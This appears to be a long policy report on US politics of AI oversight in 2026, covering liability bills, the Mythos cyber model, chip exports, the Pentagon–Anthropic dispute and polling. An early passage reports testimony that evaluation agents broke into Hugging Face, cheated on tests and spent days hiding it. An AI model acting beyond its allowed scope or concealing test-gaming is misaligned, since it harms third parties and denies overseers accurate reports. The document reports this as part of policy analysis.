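
Hawley also leads a Senate subcommittee that deals with disaster management. In early September he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 30 September, the day after Trump announced the voluntary accord with six companies, Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

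Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout development, which would catch problems that a single check before release would miss.

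At the hearing, Hawley argued that AI agents are "a product" and that people who make one recklessly should be liable for the damage if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), this put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

### Making companies pay

Hawley had begun with ordinary product liability. In the same week as the evaluation bill, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims when an AI system harms them. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Hawley's office presented the bill mainly as a way for parents and other consumers to sue.

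His 2026 proposal, introduced with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers. The Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) calls it the AI Agent Accountability Act and describes its terms. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and had failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

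The bill addresses a real difficulty with hacking laws. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that these laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. The Hugging Face break-in could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending it. Existing law may still cover some cases. On 29 September, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in under California's computer-access law. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

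Frontier developers test whether their models can hack, so they could rarely deny knowing about this ability. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Hawley's evaluation programme could help courts decide this by recording what testers had told the developer, but classified results might be difficult to use in open court.

Hawley summed up his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, that means strict liability, but his bill makes companies liable only if they were at fault. Ohm recommended strict liability for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Sacks also thinks developers should be held responsible in court for unsafe products, so liability is the part of Hawley's programme most likely to win over opponents of a testing agency, though they would probably resist the criminal penalties.

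Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. Neither of Hawley's two main proposals would impose a pause, but a developer facing fines, lawsuits and possible prison terms might well release its models more slowly.

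## What do security officials and China hawks want?

Many national-security hawks start from the point Joni Ernst made at Hawley's hearing, that China would not pause if America did. But their concern for American power can lead them to opposite conclusions. Those who think mainly about the race with China oppose anything that slows American developers, and so side with Sacks. Others, who think mainly about attacks on banks and power grids, want the government to see a dangerous model before anybody else does, and may end up agreeing with Bannon.

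The two worries conflict less than they seem to, because a review delays a model's release but not the developer's research. Officials can ask a company to hold back the public release while American agencies and selected businesses use the model. Chinese and Russian hackers get access to a publicly released model on the same day as American hospitals, so even a hawk who wants faster development may want to delay a release.

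Hawks and populists also want different things from a test. Bannon's co-signatories wanted to protect the public from companies they distrust. An intelligence agency wants to know what a model can do so that the government can fix its own systems and perhaps use the model against other countries. It has little reason to publish the results, because they could help attackers. Voluntary access will satisfy the agency as long as every important developer grants it. If one refuses, there will be a stronger case for making access mandatory. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has already proposed a mandatory NSA review.

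### What Mythos changed

Anthropic made this argument urgent on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. It wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws (quoted in Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, the company said that Mythos could do this in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to.

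Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared a model like Mythos would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The company therefore kept Mythos off the market and started Project Glasswing, which gave a preview of the model to companies that run or write important software, including Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. Defenders need the head start because they have to write a fix and install it on millions of machines, and an attacker can exploit any machine that is still unpatched.

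Most of the early claims about Mythos came from the company that made it, and some cybersecurity experts dismissed the panic as premature. But within about six weeks OpenAI had a model, GPT-5.5, that was almost as capable, according to its own tests and those of Britain's AI Security Institute (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). These results make it hard to dismiss the claims about Mythos as marketing, and they show how little time a company can give defenders by restricting its own model.

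Both kinds of hawk could cite Anthropic's Mythos model to support their position. It was evidence that an American company led the field, which is a reason not to restrict the company. But a private company had also built something close to a cyberweapon and decided for itself who would receive it. Anthropic briefed senior officials before it let outsiders use the model, though no law required it to.

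### How Bessent, Cairncross and the NSA responded

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the chief executives of large banks to discuss the model. Canada's central bank also met the country's major lenders, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. Banks were a concern because an attack on one can spread to others through payments and loans. Bessent then pressed for an executive order. The order Trump eventually signed gives the Treasury a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can cooperate on finding and repairing flaws.

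The National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in 2021, is supposed to coordinate cyber policy across the government. Sean Cairncross, who has held the post since August 2025, said in mid-April that his office was in touch with AI companies about Glasswing, according to Nextgov's *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says* (2026). Politico reported that Bessent pushed for the order partly because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system.

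Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, finds this hesitancy hard to explain, because Cairncross had promised the Senate more exchange of information with industry, and the draft order provided for that. Frazier also points to the office's weakness. It has 85 employees and little authority over other agencies, and Cairncross told senators he had no technical background in the field. Local utilities were in a worse position. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) described water and gas suppliers struggling to update their systems while funding cuts and political fights complicated the federal response.

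On 13 May members of Congress asked Cairncross to convene companies and agencies, plan for the large number of flaws that AI would uncover, and expand trusted defenders' access to the AI tools that find them (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). At the Black Hat security conference in August, Cairncross said he wanted defenders to have the technology quickly and a flexible structure for sharing information, but that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He therefore shares Bessent's goal of protecting American systems and Sacks's dislike of rules.

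The NSA reportedly responded by using the model. Two unnamed sources told Axios in April that the agency had Mythos Preview, though Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain weeks earlier. Axios found that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026).

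The White House also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, citing national security. Wider access increases the risk of a leak, but companies denied access can't use the model to protect their software. Kahn notes that officials did not scrutinise OpenAI in the same way when it widened access to GPT-5.5. Because a comparable model was spreading under looser conditions, the block probably hindered defenders more than attackers.

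### Who wants what inside the administration

Curi places Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, among the officials who have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including CAISI's voluntary reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, are on the other side. This account relies heavily on anonymous sources, and several officials do not clearly belong to either side.

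Wiles wants far less oversight than the populists do. In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might review AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Wiles replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Bessent, as far as is known, has also sought only voluntary access. The pro-oversight faction in the White House would therefore have rejected the central demand of Bannon's letter.

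Michael's opposition to oversight is less expected, since a defence official might want the first look at a dangerous model. Curi reports that he worries about slower development and about rules that would reduce competition among the leading companies. The military has a practical interest in that competition. It had relied on Anthropic alone for AI in its classified systems, and in May Michael promised that it would "never again" depend on one model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Rules that only the richest developers could afford to follow would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

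The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies also argued heatedly over who should test models, according to the Washington Post. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep the lead. The job can require classified information and advanced hacking skills, which the NSA has but CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, which gives it a reason to keep some flaws secret instead of having companies repair them. An agency that only tested models would not have this conflict of interest.

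Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force that must now reconcile these camps under Jay Clayton, told Curi that everybody agreed with the president that "we need to win". That is probably true, but it does little to resolve their dispute, because Bessent, who fears an attack that cripples American banks, and Sacks, who fears a review that holds up American models, could both say they are trying to win.

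### Should American companies sell AI chips to China?

China hawks disagree over chip exports with the technology executives who use the same arguments about China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips best suited to training AI. Chinese companies design capable chips but have trouble making enough of them, so hawks regard limited computing power as the weak point of China's AI industry and want to keep it limited.

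Nvidia's Jensen Huang replies that export bans give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, a protected home market. He argues that sales to China keep Chinese developers using American technology and help pay for American research. Sacks took a similar position as AI czar.

Trump has sided with each of them in turn. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened chip the company had designed to satisfy earlier rules. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25% going to the government. The Commerce Department wrote this into a rule in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule capped sales to China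 at half the volume sold in the United States, and Nvidia's newest generation of chips stayed off limits.

Republicans led much of the resistance in Congress, usually with Democratic partners. By the end of January 2026 they had four main proposals:

- **GAIN AI Act:** Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren wanted chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate put the measure in its defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December.
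- **Chip Security Act:** Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced this bill in May 2025. Exported chips would need a way to confirm their location, which would make smuggling harder.
- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed giving Congress 30 days to review, and possibly block, licences for advanced chips, much as it can with large arms sales. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January.
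- **Remote Access Security Act:** The House passed this bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January. It would extend export controls to Chinese companies that rent restricted chips over the internet instead of buying them.

Almost every Republican on Mast's committee voted to let Congress challenge the president on a question of national security, even though Sacks had publicly endorsed a social media post that called the bill a plot by Trump's enemies. The bill is still far from becoming law, and Trump could veto any bill that undid a deal he had announced himself.

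Anthropic sides with the hawks in this dispute. Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that selling such chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A senator who wants strict export controls therefore agrees with Anthropic about chips, but could agree with either Anthropic or Sacks about testing.

The chip sales are also a problem for people who oppose testing because of the race with China. A three-month review delays one product, while a shipment of chips increases Chinese developers' training capacity for years, so anyone who cared only about the American lead should worry more about the chips. Sacks can answer that China would otherwise build up Huawei, and that Beijing has sometimes told its companies not to buy Nvidia's products, as it did with the H20 in 2025. Such refusals limit the harm from the sales, but they also weaken the argument that selling chips will keep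 China dependent on American technology.

Export policy looked even stranger during the June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A British bank could not use Anthropic's best public model, but a Chinese company could still apply to buy the chips to train a model of its own. Commerce did authorise release to certain trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

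### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used national-security powers against Anthropic because the company would not remove safety limits. The department had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked the company to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses".

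Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. It already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can now do.

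Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also mentioned using the Defense Production Act, the basis of Biden's reporting rules, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The two threats conflict, since applying the label would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the act would imply that the country needed it.

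Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Michael wrote the four-page memo that justified the formal designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the official letter, he emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." By August the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings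 nobody can fully inspect.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and broken procurement law. She struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

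That fear has some basis. Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model, but it trains its models to refuse certain requests, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the federal public health agency. Other developers also train their models to refuse requests, so this training does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. Testing can find many unwanted refusals in advance, and the Defense Department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before military staff use it. Lin noted that the government never explained in its record why those tests were insufficient.

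The dispute shows that government pressure on an AI company is different from a safety policy. A safety rule sets out in advance what every developer's models must not do, or which tests they must undergo. Hegseth wanted to remove limits, and he punished the one supplier that refused. Michael can consistently oppose new regulation and demand complete freedom to use Claude, because both positions leave the military with fewer restrictions. Bessent's proposals, by contrast, would have given the government more information about a model but no say over the developer's terms of use.

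Many people with long careers in national security opposed the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former security officials. Another came from a group that included Saif Khan, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration. They may well want a strong military and tight export controls and still think the government should not treat an American supplier as a saboteur over a contract.

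Other companies have reason to watch the outcome. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and someone in the contracting industry told Nextgov/FCW in April that firms feared losing work over their public stances. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors" that never raised such concerns. A developer that wants limits on military use now has to weigh them against the risk of being punished and losing work to rivals.

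In late 2026 Anthropic was still barred from military contracts under the law that the appeals court had considered. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

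## Why do the positions cut across party lines?

A politician's party is a poor predictor of their position on AI policy. It predicts voters' views slightly better. Democratic voters favor regulation more than Republican voters do, but majorities in both parties want more of it than the country has. The size of the Republican majority depends a good deal on who conducts the poll and how they ask the question.

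### What do voters want?

On 22 May 2026, the day after Trump called off the signing of his order on AI testing, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters. According to the institute, 79% supported government safety tests before release, and 87% supported a power to block models that threaten national security. Kahn reported these figures without the sample size or the question wording. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its head of US policy argued at the time that public opinion was moving against Sacks.

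Another campaigning group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had got a similar result two weeks earlier from a Morning Consult poll of 750 Republican voters. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported government testing before release. Given three options, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards.

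Some of the wording in ARI's survey probably helped produce its results. The survey opened with a question about terrorists and hostile governments, and said Trump was considering the testing plan. It also asked Republicans to choose between Sacks, who would "let the private sector cook", and Bessent, who would "make sure that things stay safe".

In both polls, more people supported stopping a model than testing one, even though stopping it is the stronger measure. In ARI's poll, 81% said the government should be able to delay a release if national security experts had determined that the system posed a serious threat. Respondents did not have to consider whether that finding might be mistaken or politically motivated, which is what opponents of a veto worry about.

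The AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, tested eight wordings of a question about AI oversight in June. Support ranged from 59%, for national-security tests of the most capable models, to 78%, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. In the same survey, 64% of Republicans supported a "formal review process" before wide release, the Star-Telegram reported. Voters preferred required review to voluntary review by nearly three to one, according to the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

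At the other extreme, The Daily Signal's *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* cites a 7 May poll in which 90% of Trump voters supported vetting models before deployment. Figures for Republicans or Trump voters range from 64% to 90% within about five weeks, on roughly the same question, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as the true level of support.

Pollsters without a stake in the outcome have asked broader questions. The University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence* topline report, 2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the speed of AI development (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran a Fox News poll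 that asked whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
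| Fox News | 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public interest before promoting innovation | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Support formal review before wide release | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| ARI | 8–10 May | 750 Republican voters | Law should require independent testing | – | – | 71% |

The Annenberg and AP-NORC figures for Republicans are well below 79% but compatible with it, because someone who thinks the government has done about enough may still want it to test new models. In 2025 research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national-security think tank, Gallup also found majority support for testing by independent experts, though these experts need not work for the government.

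Most Republican voters appear to favour some kind of test before AI is released, and few appear to want Washington to do nothing. Only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, according to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026). About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies, but those are very different policies, and a voter who wants broad principles might be content with a voluntary accord.

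### Do they care enough to vote on it?

AI probably isn't a major concern for voters yet. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues they said they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry's super PACs had targeted in his failed run for Congress. Bores would have liked a higher ranking, so the result is unlikely to reflect bias in his favour.

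Neither party currently has much to gain from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said that neither party would do a good job. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But a voter who dislikes his policy and doesn't trust the Democrats to do better has little reason to switch.

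Data centres may be an exception. Between the spring and summer waves of the Annenberg survey, opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, within the margin of error. A data centre affects a particular town's electricity and land, and residents know which official approved it. Tests of frontier models don't affect any particular town's voters in this way.

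### How the Democrats divide

Democratic politicians agree that Congress should act, but they disagree about how far to go and whether to bargain with Republicans. The most drastic proposal comes from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, and Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They want to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and imprison violators for up to 20 years, according to Basu.

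Sanders also wants the government to take half of each major AI company. He announced the plan in June, arguing that the companies had built their models out of the public's writing, art and online posts. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) explains that the government would use its voting shares and board seats to block harmful decisions, and might pay dividends to citizens as Alaska does from its oil revenue. Trump said the same week that he would talk to AI companies about government stakes. He spoke of making the public "a partner", which is a weaker role than the boardroom veto Sanders proposes.

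Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sought a compromise with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In June they published the draft that combined federal duties for large developers with a three-year block on some state laws. A commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer rejected it the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the block on state laws, as did ARI. Trahan did not win over the Republican leadership either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favoured preemption but said he would look to a committee chairman for a bill instead of Obernolte.

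This quarrel was partly about timing. Lieu promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, ready for a House that his party hoped to control. Trahan was trying to get something through the sitting Congress, which meant accepting preemption. A Democrat could share her view of the danger and still think preemption was too much to concede.

Other Democrats made smaller requests. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota worked with John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee with the power to compel testimony, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Basu seems right that the party had urgency but no doctrine.

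### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Sanders said regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". Bannon promised that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Both think a few companies have too much power, and both want stronger controls than the voluntary tests Trump ordered in June.

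Sanders and Bannon disagreed sharply about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying the party chips and access to American technology, before turning to regulation at home. It would be difficult to do both. A quarantine might pressure Beijing into accepting a pause, but Bannon did not present it as a way to do that.

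Sanders blamed Trump, whose ignorance of AI he called "truly embarrassing", while Bannon has blamed the technology companies for the president's unwillingness to regulate, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026). Blaming the companies lets Bannon attack the policy and stay loyal to Trump.

Their split over China resembles the split among voters. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Republicans might still accept a treaty if Trump made it. In ARI's survey, 77% of them supported an agreement with China. However, the question described Trump forcing Beijing to accept American rules, and a treaty probably wouldn't work that way.

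The Future of Life Institute organised the assembly, so it is partly evidence of what a well-funded advocacy group can arrange. Even so, each man risked annoying his own supporters by appearing with the other.

### The Republicans who contradicted Trump

The same week, Trump wrote that the dangers of AI were a "hoax" and that the country needed only a "High IQ" president to manage the technology. More than a dozen Republican members of Congress then told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

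Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote in 2025 to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, said, "It's not a hoax." John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "the Terminator risk", meaning AI systems that no longer work for people. In the House, Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who usually support Trump, also disagreed with him on the record. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, had already said that Amodei's essay convinced him that "we must slow down development".

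Mike Johnson defended the president. He argued that Trump had dismissed only the prediction that everybody would be dead in ten years, and he described the alarm as the usual pre-election panic.

A legislator risks fairly little by saying that a danger is real. Hawley and Nick Langworthy of New York went further and argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI, but most of the remarks did not commit the speaker to supporting a bill. The House left Washington that week and did not plan to return until after the midterms. The interviews are good evidence that Republicans did not feel bound by Trump's view of the risk, but much weaker evidence that they would vote for mandatory testing.

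### Three questions that divide people differently

People who disagree about AI oversight usually disagree on at least one of three questions: whether the danger is grave, whether the companies can be trusted to deal with it, and whether the federal government can be trusted with a veto. The answers in the table are this report's own inferences from each person's public statements and conduct, and some of these people would probably dispute their row.

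| | Is the danger grave? | Can the companies be trusted? | Can Washington be trusted with a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | No | Mostly, if courts can punish them | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg | For some models | Yes, if they work with officials | No |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Largely, with outside assessors | No |
| Scott Bessent | Yes, for banks and infrastructure | Enough for voluntary access | Has not sought one |
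| Dario Amodei | Yes | Only with outside checks | Yes, within narrow limits |
| Josh Hawley | Yes | No | Partly: his bill compels tests but sets no pass mark |
| Steve Bannon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bernie Sanders | Yes | No | Yes, and with half the shares |

Whether people want a federal veto depends on whether they expect AI companies to cooperate, as well as on how much they fear AI. Altman and Bessent expect serious harm from badly handled models, but they think the companies will cooperate, so they prefer voluntary arrangements. Hawley, Bannon and Sanders do not expect cooperation and want the government to compel the companies. Amodei, unusually, runs one of the companies and is asking for the government to have the power to stop it.

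Republicans tend to trust business more than government, and Democrats the reverse, but this pattern no longer holds on AI. Conservatives' grievances against the technology platforms have weakened their trust in business, and Democrats who would usually favour a strong regulator know that an AI regulator would answer to Trump.

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI shifted in opposite directions in the two parties between 2024 and February 2026, a period in which the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Majorities of both parties, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, also doubted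 that companies would develop AI responsibly.

Since 67% of all adults doubted the government and 59% doubted the companies, at least 26% doubted both. These people may think AI is dangerous but trust nobody to control it. In a December 2025 poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

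Many voters want the government to act on AI even though they doubt it will regulate well. A Fox News poll early in 2026 found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, and in May 77% called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. This combination may partly explain the appeal of a ban or of liability in court, which leave less to officials' judgement than licensing does.

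Bannon and Sanders answer the three questions in nearly the same way but want opposite policies on China. Distinguishing their positions would require a fourth question about whether Beijing would keep an agreement.

### Would money, elections or novelty explain it better?

Financial interest explains some individuals' positions well. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang all have a financial interest in fast releases, and all oppose a federal power to delay them. It is a weaker explanation for Altman and Amodei, who run competing AI companies but disagree about a veto, unless Amodei's proposal is meant to burden his rivals. It doesn't explain Hawley's position. Donors may have more influence on party leaders, which would help explain why Trump's policy is so much looser than his voters want. Sanders evidently thinks so, since in his speech on 15 September he asked AI executives to stop funding super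 PACs against candidates who want strict rules.

Electoral calculation could explain the position of Rogers, who was running in a swing state, and perhaps those of the House members who contradicted Trump seven weeks before an election. But Cramer, Tillis, Kennedy and Hawley were not running for re-election in November, and Tillis was retiring. Voters also ranked AI last of 13 issues, so a politician gains little electorally by taking a stand on it. Still, 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, and a senator might want an early record on it.

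The most serious rival explanation is that AI is too new for party loyalty to shape people's positions. Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist, has used repeated surveys of the same people to show that voters often adopt the policies of politicians they already support. If neither party has a settled position on AI, voters have no party position to adopt, and opinion may divide along party lines once leaders choose sides. The reversal in Pew's figures fits this account, because trust in the government as a regulator shifted with control of the White House.

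Trump did choose a side, but by the autumn Republican voters had not clearly followed him. In AP-NORC interviews about ten days after the "hoax" post, 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. In the Annenberg survey, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation was 53% in the spring and 58% in the summer, a difference that could be chance but shows no sign of falling support. Ten days is a short time, though, and a few years of consistent messages from party leaders could have more effect.

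AI is a new issue without a party line, so politicians are free to disagree about it. Their views of the danger, the companies and the government help explain which positions they take. If a Democrat became president, Bannon would have less reason to want a federal veto and Lieu's colleagues would have more, so the present alliances could break up even if nobody changed their mind about AI itself.

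Elon Musk does not fit any of these explanations well. His past support for a pause in AI development and for California's 2024 safety bill suggests that he considers AI a grave danger and does not object to government power in itself. Yet in May 2026 he reportedly lobbied against a federal scheme that was only voluntary.

Musk's business interests explain more of this. He founded his AI company in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking others to pause, and a pause would have given him time to catch up. By 2026, a federal review could have delayed his releases. But self-interest does not explain his support for the California bill, which would have imposed legal duties on his own company too. In May, his access to the president mattered more than his reasons, since he reportedly gave the same advice as Sacks, who thinks fears of AI are exaggerated.

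## Why was the May 2026 executive order withdrawn, and what did the June order keep?

Anonymous sources say Musk advised Trump against the May order, which Musk denies. Much of what has been reported about the withdrawal relies on anonymous sources. The draft leaked in May and the order Trump signed on 2 June are firmer evidence, and they differ in only two important ways.

### From the first reports to the cancelled ceremony

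On 7 May, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump was considering a working group of officials and companies to study how to evaluate frontier models before release. Fortune called this a "policy pirouette" because the administration had until then attacked Biden's safety efforts as burdensome.

The next day, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft that would bring AI companies into existing programmes for sharing information about cyberattacks but would not require government approval for new models. The Humans First letter, sent a week later, asked for a requirement the drafters had already decided against.

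Officials briefed the large technology companies in the week of 18 May. On 20 May, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the order would set up voluntary vetting of AI models but postpone deciding what to do about a model that did badly. The same day, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the following afternoon.

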